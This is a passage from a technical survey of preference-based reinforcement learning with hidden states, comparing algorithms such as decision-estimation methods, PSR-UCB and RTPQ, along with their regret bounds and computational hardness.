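which compares each policy only with $\pi^\star$. In the three-user example, the uniform mixture beats $A$ exactly half the time. A learner that always plays $A$ has zero regret, although $C$ beats it with probability 2/3. PbOP may still find a winner because of how it selects policies, but low regret in this sense doesn't prove that it has. Theorem 13 rules out this case by bounding the duality gap, which considers the strongest opponent.

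### Learning with a single player

Wang and colleagues leave open whether finding a von Neumann winner reduces to standard reinforcement learning with one player. Such a reduction would allow the use of the many existing algorithms for fixed rewards. For final-state preferences, a single adversarial algorithm is enough, because it can play against a fresh run of its own current policy. Every policy beats itself exactly half the time, so a regret of $R$ over $K$ rounds implies a duality gap of at most $2R/K$ for the mixture of its policies. This deduction requires the regret guarantee to hold when the rewards depend on the current policy, as the definition of an adversarial process allows. The rewards still change from round to round, so the deduction doesn't settle whether standard algorithms would work.

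*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses similar self-play. In its experiments, a trajectory's reward is its average preference against a queue of 1,000 other trajectories. As the policy improves, the queue changes, and so does the reward for the same behaviour.

For single-step problems, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that regret under general preferences can grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The learner chooses one response to each prompt and is penalized for moving away from a reference policy, usually the language model before preference training. Each round, it plays the equilibrium of its best estimate of the preferences, with no optimism added, and compares the resulting response with one from the reference policy.

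This works because the penalty keeps the probability of every response under the equilibrium policy within a factor $e^{\eta}$ of its probability under the reference policy, where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. Responses that are likely under the equilibrium policy therefore keep appearing in the data. The regret bound contains the same factor $e^\eta$, which is 2.7 for $\eta=1$ and about 22,000 for $\eta=10$, so weakening the penalty to approach the ordinary von Neumann winner makes the bound grow exponentially in $\eta$. The analysis covers a setting with no dynamics to learn, whereas in a POMDP a reference policy may rarely reach the histories that a better policy must reach.

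## Other algorithms and the computation they need

Most guarantees for POMDPs so far rest on OMLE, which searches all plausible models for the one with the highest achievable value. Nobody knows how to do this search efficiently, and many classes also need their own exploration strategy. Other general algorithms avoid one or both of these problems, though few have guarantees for comparison feedback.

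### Weighing regret against information

Chen, Mei and Bai (2022), in *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients*, extend a 2021 framework by Foster and co-authors to several learning goals, including learning from preferences. The learner keeps a distribution $\mu$ of weights over all candidate models. In each round, it chooses a distribution $p$ over policies that keeps the following quantity small for every candidate model $M$:

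$$\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}\Big[V^\star_M-V^\pi_M-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\bar M\sim\mu}\,D^2\big(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

Here $M(\pi)$ is the distribution of the data under model $M$ and policy $\pi$, $D^2$ is based on the squared Hellinger distance, and $\lambda$ sets the value of information. The difference $V^\star_M-V^\pi_M$ is the learner's loss if $M$ is true. The last term is a credit for information, which is large when $M$ predicts different data from the models with most of the weight. After each episode, the learner multiplies each model's weight by a power of the data's probability under that model.

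The decision-estimation coefficient is the smallest worst-case value the learner can achieve under the least favourable weights. With $|\mathcal M|$ candidate models, regret over $T$ episodes is at most $T$ times the coefficient, plus $10\lambda\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta)$. If the coefficient is $d/\lambda$, choosing $\lambda$ to minimise this bound gives regret of order $\sqrt{dT\ln|\mathcal M|}$.

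This method finds its own exploration policies. In the earlier example of a robot that forfeits its reward whenever it switches on a lamp, the credit for information can make switching on the lamp worthwhile. Suppose the coefficient would be $d/\lambda$ if exploring lost no reward. A learner that explores with probability $q$ loses at most $q$ in reward per episode and collects a fraction $q$ of the information, so its coefficient is at most about $q+d/(\lambda q)$. With $q=\sqrt{d/\lambda}$ this is $2\sqrt{d/\lambda}$, and the regret bound becomes $(d\ln|\mathcal M|)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$, the usual rate for problems where information and reward require different actions.

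### The preference coefficient and its gap for POMDPs

In the preference version, the learner chooses pairs of policies and the evaluator compares their trajectories. The preference function can be arbitrary, so the comparisons may form cycles. With $W$ again the probability that one policy beats another, the regret of a round is

$$\max_{\pi^\star}\;\mathbb E_{(\pi_1,\pi_2)\sim p}\big[W(\pi^\star,\pi_1)+W(\pi^\star,\pi_2)-1\big].$$

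The strongest opponent can change from round to round, so always playing $A$ in the three-user example incurs a regret of 1/3 per round, whereas the regret defined in *Human-in-the-loop* can be zero. If the total regret is $R$, the mixture of all policies played has a duality gap of at most $R/T$, so low regret leads to a von Neumann winner.

Chen and colleagues prove the same kind of regret bound with a preference-based coefficient. They also prove a loose lower bound on regret. When the coefficient is $d/\lambda$, this bound is only of order $d$, up to logarithms, while the upper bound grows as $\sqrt T$.

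The paper lists $m$-step revealing POMDPs and B-stable PSRs among the classes where preference-based learning achieves regret of order $T^{2/3}$, but the printed proof has a gap. The proposition that bounds the preference coefficient requires the compared policies themselves to provide all the information, whereas for PSRs the paper uses exploration policies with random actions. For this case, the appendix bounds the coefficients for rewards, reward-free learning and model estimation, but not the one for preferences.

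Another theorem in the paper suggests a repair. It bounds the preference coefficient at $\lambda$ by twice the ordinary coefficient at $\lambda/2$ for a simpler task, in which the learner plays against a known opponent and gets a reward of 1 when the evaluator prefers its trajectory. In this task, the learner can mix the exploration policies with the policies it wants to test, as in the lamp example. For $m$-step revealing POMDPs, the regret would then be of order

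$$\Big[\Big(\frac{SA^mH^2}{\alpha^2}+d_{\mathcal C}\Big)\big(\ln|\Theta|+\ln|\mathcal C|\big)\Big]^{1/3}T^{2/3},$$

up to logarithms, where $\mathcal C$ is the class of preference functions and $d_{\mathcal C}$ measures its complexity. This is a sketch that combines results from the paper, not a theorem in it.

The bound multiplies the complexity of the dynamics by the log-size of the preference class because the algorithm treats each pair of a dynamics model and a preference function as one model. The analysis of P-OMLE avoids this product. Suppose a weak sensor makes the first term in the round brackets one million, $\ln|\Theta|$ is 100, $d_{\mathcal C}$ is 20 and $\ln|\mathcal C|$ is 2,000. Computing separate products for dynamics and preferences and adding them gives about 100 million, while the joint product is about 2.1 billion.

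### Sampling a model instead of searching for one

Posterior sampling draws one model at random according to the weights and runs a policy derived from it. Chen and colleagues analyse a version that gives extra weight to models that predict a high value, which encourages exploration. They construct a problem with $N$ actions and no dynamics in which OMLE may need a number of episodes proportional to $N$, while posterior sampling needs only a power of $\ln N$.

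Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022) give a general framework that covers POMDPs and PSRs. Their generalized eluder coefficient compares the error in predicting a new policy's performance with the error on earlier data, much like the condition behind OMLE. The framework assumes ordinary rewards. To use comparisons, the learner could multiply each model's weight by the probability that model gives the evaluator's answers, but the analysis would also have to bound errors in the utility.

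### Bonuses for unfamiliar histories

When states are visible, an exploration bonus can depend on visit counts, as in POR-UCBVI. Counting histories in a POMDP would be useless because almost every history is new. *Provably Efficient UCB-type Algorithms For Learning Predictive State Representations* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2023) instead bases the bonus on a history's prediction features, which are the probabilities of the core tests after that history.

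For the two-room robot, these features are the probabilities that the next reading is bright or dark. If the robot waits, they are (0.68, 0.32) after the readings bright, dark, bright and (0.32, 0.68) after dark, bright, dark. After three bright readings they are about (0.79, 0.21), which is 1.31 times the first vector minus 0.31 times the second. Data from the first two histories therefore also help predict what follows the third. The natural measure of novelty is

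$$\big\|\bar\psi(\tau_h)\big\|_{U_h^{-1}},\qquad U_h=\sum_{\tau_h'}\bar\psi(\tau_h')\,\bar\psi(\tau_h')^\top,$$

where $\bar\psi$ is the vector of prediction features and the sum runs over the histories collected so far, usually with a small regularizing term. After 1,000 samples of each of the first two histories, it is only about 0.04 for three bright readings, even if the robot has never seen them.

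The true features are unknown, so the algorithm, PSR-UCB, uses features computed from its fitted model. An estimation step keeps these features reliable enough for the bonus to bound the total variation distance between the fitted and the true model. PSR-UCB then looks for a policy that reaches unfamiliar histories and follows it with the action sequences of core tests. Once the fitted model is accurate enough, the algorithm stops and returns a single near-optimal policy for that model, instead of a random mixture like OMLE's. When the rank of the PSR is small, the number of episodes depends on the rank and $\varepsilon$ in the same way as the best known bound.

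Huang and colleagues assume a known reward, which can be any function of the trajectory with values between 0 and 1. A version for comparisons would also need to explore the utility. If the utility is linear in known trajectory features $\phi$, the learner could estimate it by maximum likelihood and maximize a value of the form

$$\mathbb E^\pi_{\hat\theta}\Big[\hat u(\tau)-\hat u(\tau_0)+c_1\|\phi(\tau)-\phi(\tau_0)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}+c_2\,b(\tau)\Big].$$

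Here $\hat\theta$ is the fitted model, $\tau_0$ is a reference trajectory, $\Sigma$ summarizes the earlier comparisons and $b$ is the bonus for the dynamics. The constant $c_1$ must grow as $1/\kappa$, and $c_2$ must cover the full range of the estimated utility and its bonus. If regret doesn't matter, a simpler design explores with $b$ alone until the model is accurate, then selects policy pairs for comparison as REGIME does. Neither version has a published proof.

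The same paper extends the method to fixed datasets of $K$ episodes. It bounds the learned policy's shortfall by order $C_\infty/\sqrt K$ against any policy that the data cover, where $C_\infty$ measures the coverage. A fixed dataset of comparisons would also have to cover the differences in utility that matter for choosing a policy.

### Q-learning with histories as states

Mao, Fan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, propose an algorithm called Recursive Trajectory-based Preference Q-Learning (RTPQ). Like GOLF, it learns functions that predict future reward (Q-functions), but from comparisons of whole trajectories. Its regret grows as $\sqrt T$ and depends on the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension, a measure designed to capture both the length of the trajectories and the comparative form of the feedback. In linear MDPs with $d$ features, this dimension is of order $dH$, and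 the regret is of order

$$dH\sqrt T\,\max\big(H^{3/2},\,1/\kappa\big),$$

up to logarithms. They call $\kappa$ a problem-dependent constant, and it plays the same role in the bound as the slope constant.

Mao and colleagues describe this as the first general, near-optimal guarantee for broad function classes. The earlier $\sqrt K$ bound in *Human-in-the-loop* also covers general function classes, but its algorithm learns a transition model instead of Q-functions.

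RTPQ can be applied to a POMDP by treating each history as a state, but the linear-MDP bound is then useless because the number of features $d$ must be too large. In a linear MDP, the matrix of transition probabilities has rank at most $d$. Each row of this matrix corresponds to a history and an action. Two different history-action pairs never lead to the same next history, so the rows have no nonzero entries in common and are linearly independent. Therefore $d$ must be at least the number of history-action pairs just before the last observation, which is $(OA)^{H-1}$. This is 64 for the robot and $10^{18}$ for the problem with ten observations, ten actions and ten steps.

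This calculation concerns linear MDPs and doesn't rule out a smaller dimension for a well-chosen class of Q-functions. But for $m$-step revealing POMDPs with $m\ge2$, the lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$ means that the dimension and the other factors in a $\sqrt T$ bound can't all be polynomial. The one-step case has no such lower bound, so a small dimension remains possible there.

The dimension can be large even when the states are visible. In the two-step example from *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, learning from total rewards takes exponentially many episodes even though the transitions are known. A polynomial regret bound for comparisons would contradict this, so some factor in the comparison bound must be exponential in this example.

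In $m$-step decodable POMDPs, the learner can use windows of the last $m$ observations and the actions between them as visible states, instead of whole histories. With one feature for each window and next action, it is a linear MDP with $(OA)^m$ features. For a utility that adds up scores for observation-action pairs, RTPQ's bound becomes

$$(OA)^m\,H\sqrt T\,\max\big(H^{3/2},\,1/\kappa\big).$$

The paper does not state this substitution as a theorem. It gives a better rate in $T$ than the $T^{2/3}$ that follows from the analysis of P-OMLE, but adds a factor of $O^m$. With $m=2$, ten observations and ten actions, there are 10,000 features.

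### What each round has to compute

In round $t$, OMLE solves

$$\max_{\theta}\;\max_{\pi}\;V^\pi_\theta\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad L_t(\theta)\ge\max_{\theta'}L_t(\theta')-\beta,$$

where $L_t$ is the log-likelihood of the data so far. Even the right-hand side of the constraint is hard to compute, because the likelihood of a model with hidden states can have many local maxima. The learner then has to search the set of plausible models, which has no convenient shape, and find the best policy for each model it considers.

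P-OMLE adds a utility to the search, which is relatively easy to handle with a logistic link and a utility linear in $d$ features. The log-likelihood of the answers is concave in the weights, so the plausible weights form a convex set. If the learner encloses this set in a polytope with $2d$ corners, the most optimistic weights for any fixed model lie at one of the corners, and the learner only has to solve $2d$ ordinary planning problems for that model. The polytope can be wider than the original set by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, which increases the utility term in the regret bound by the same factor. The polytope idea is standard in linear bandits but is not part of the analysis by Wang and colleagues.

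The other algorithms replace the search with different computations.

| Algorithm | Computation in each round | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| P-OMLE | Best combination of plausible model, utility and policy | Search over the confidence set, with planning for each model |
| Decision-estimation method | Distribution over policy pairs that minimizes the worst case over all models | Huge numbers of policies and models |
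| Posterior sampling | One random model and a policy for it | Keeping weights on the entire class |
| PSR-UCB | One fitted model and the policy with the largest expected bonus | Planning with a reward that depends on the history |

Keeping a weight for each model quickly becomes impossible. If the robot's probabilities are the same at every step, seven numbers describe its environment: four for the transitions, two for the sensor and one for the starting room. Rounding each to the nearest hundredth still leaves about $10^{14}$ models. Chen and colleagues name computational efficiency as a limitation of their approach.

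Huang and colleagues call PSR-UCB computationally tractable given an oracle for supervised learning, a routine that fits the model to data. The algorithm does not have to search over a confidence set, but it still has to plan in the fitted model.

### Why planning can be hard even with a known model

Planning means finding a good policy for a known environment. When states are visible and rewards add up over steps, the learner can compute the best action in each state by working backwards from the last step. With hidden states, it would have to do this for each belief, and the number of possible beliefs can grow exponentially with $H$. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that exact planning in finite-horizon POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory.

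A simpler construction shows why planning is at least NP-hard. It uses a logical formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, where a clause looks like "$x_1$ or not $x_3$ or $x_7$". One clause is drawn at random, and the learner doesn't see which. At step $h$, the learner's action sets $x_h$ to true or false. All observations are blank until the last, which shows whether the assignment satisfies the clause. The environment needs only $m+1$ hidden states, one for each clause not yet satisfied and one for success. If success earns a reward of 1, the value of a plan is the fraction of clauses it satisfies. A policy with value above $1-1/m$ therefore exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula, and deciding this is a standard NP-complete problem.

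A complicated utility can make planning just as hard even when no states are hidden. Suppose the environment has only one state, and the utility is the fraction of clauses that the action sequence satisfies. This utility is linear in $m$ known features, so its eluder dimension is of order $m$, up to logarithmic factors. A learner could estimate the weights from a moderate number of comparisons and still have no efficient way to find the best action sequence. Additive utilities avoid this problem, as do utilities that score short windows of consecutive observations and actions.

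### Short memory in observable POMDPs

Two 2022 papers by Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi show that planning and learning become much easier in one-step observable POMDPs. Observations in these POMDPs are informative enough that a learner can ignore the distant past and still have a nearly correct belief about the current state.

Suppose the robot waits for ten steps and gets eight dark readings and two bright ones. If it initially gave the kitchen a probability of 50%, that probability is now about 0.02%. If it started at 90%, the probability is now about 0.2%. Either way, the robot is now almost certain that it is in the workshop.

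The general argument uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Let $b$ be the true belief before an observation and $\hat b$ the belief of a learner that started with a uniform guess, and let $b'$ and $\hat b'$ be their updates after the observation. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(b'\,\|\,\hat b')\big]=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\hat b)-\mathrm{KL}(\mathbb O b\,\|\,\mathbb O\hat b)\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\hat b)-2\alpha^2\,\mathrm{TV}(b,\hat b)^2,$$

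where $\alpha$ is the observability constant. The inequality combines Pinsker's inequality with the definition of observability. Transitions can't increase the divergence, and it starts at no more than $\ln S$. Over $t$ steps, the average squared distance between the two beliefs is therefore at most $\ln S/(2\alpha^2t)$. Unlike the filtering result of Zolnouri and Cayci, this argument doesn't require noisy transitions.

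By this argument alone, the memory would have to grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi prove that a window of order

$$L=\frac{\ln(SH/\varepsilon)}{\alpha^4}$$

is enough for near-optimal planning. The planner treats each window of $L$ observations and actions as a state, which gives about $(OA)^L$ states. Its running time is quasi-polynomial for fixed $\alpha$, meaning that the exponent grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption about the hardness of logical formulas, they also prove a matching lower bound, so a polynomial-time planner is unlikely to exist.

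Their learning algorithm has the same kind of guarantee when the dynamics are unknown, and needs neither optimism nor an intractable oracle. It finds a small set of policies that together reach the relevant hidden states, and uses data from those policies to estimate transitions between windows. However, the number of episodes also becomes quasi-polynomial, whereas OMLE needs only polynomially many.

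The guarantee is still far from practical. For the usual sensor, an episode of 1,000 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives $L\approx76$ before constants, which means $4^{76}\approx6\times10^{45}$ windows. The robot's beliefs converge much faster than the formula implies.

### Using comparisons with a short-memory learner

P2R can't directly supply the rewards for this learning algorithm because it returns one noisy label for the whole trajectory, and this label can depend on observations that have already left the window. A planner that works backwards from the last step couldn't determine which windows contributed to the label. The general coin-flip conversion for robustness doesn't solve this problem, and it would also require labels accurate to $1/C$, where the number of episodes $C$ is now quasi-polynomial.

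If the utility is a sum of scores for the observations at each step, the learner can estimate these scores first. There are $d=HO$ scores, and we represent each policy by the probability of each observation at each step.

1. The learner chooses a reference policy and up to $d$ further policies. The difference between any policy's probabilities and those of the reference must be a combination of the chosen policies' differences, with coefficients between $-2$ and 2. Awerbuch and Kleinberg's algorithm for such sets, called barycentric spanners, repeatedly asks for the best policy under a known additive reward. The short-memory learner can answer these requests.
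2. The learner runs each chosen policy $n$ times alongside the reference policy, and the evaluator compares each pair of trajectories once.
3. It fits the scores to all answers by maximum likelihood, which is a convex problem for the logistic link.
4. It runs the short-memory learner again with the fitted scores as a known reward.

After the third step, the squared errors in the chosen policies' values, measured relative to the reference, add up to at most order $d/(\kappa^2n)$. The error for any other policy is then at most of order $d/(\kappa\sqrt n)$. Making this smaller than $\varepsilon$ takes $n=d^2/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons per policy, or

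$$\frac{d^3}{\kappa^2\varepsilon^2}$$

in total, up to constants and logarithms.

This sketch would give a quasi-polynomial-time method for learning from comparisons in observable POMDPs. It is not a published theorem, and a full proof would have to account for the approximate answers to the requests in the first step. The method needs the same order of comparisons as OMLE with P2R and a linear utility, which needed 16 million in the earlier example. Here the evaluator judges fresh pairs of trajectories instead of answering the same questions repeatedly, and can judge them all in a single batch. The sensor's quality affects the number of episodes and the running time but not the number of comparisons.

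### Efficient algorithms for visible states

Wu and Sun's algorithm for linear MDPs learns from trajectory comparisons in polynomial time. It adds random noise to the estimated reward weights and to the value estimates. The noise leads the learner to try different policies, and the noisy reward is still a sum over steps, which makes planning easy. The usual optimistic bonus is difficult to use here because uncertainty about a trajectory's utility isn't a sum of uncertainties about single steps, so the learner can't maximize the bonus by working backwards from the last step.

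For nonlinear classes, the algorithm is posterior sampling, and its analysis depends on the eluder dimension and bracketing numbers of the transition and reward models. Treating histories as states would make this eluder dimension exponential even for some revealing POMDPs. The modified combination lock is again an example, because the prediction after a series of blank observations depends on the whole action sequence.

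Kang and Oh (2026) point out in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization* that some methods for fixed datasets rely on intractable optimization and others train unstably. They propose a method to address both problems. *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies how to identify the best policy from noisy comparisons, partly motivated by multi-turn interactions of generative models.

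Wu and Sun's algorithm for linear MDPs also works in an $m$-step decodable POMDP with an additive utility if the learner treats each window of $m$ observations as a state, as with RTPQ. The running time, the regret and the number of comparisons are then polynomial in $(OA)^m$ and the other parameters of their bounds. This follows by substitution and is not a theorem in their paper. The method is practical only for short windows and few possible observations, but it doesn't have to search over models or plan with hidden states.
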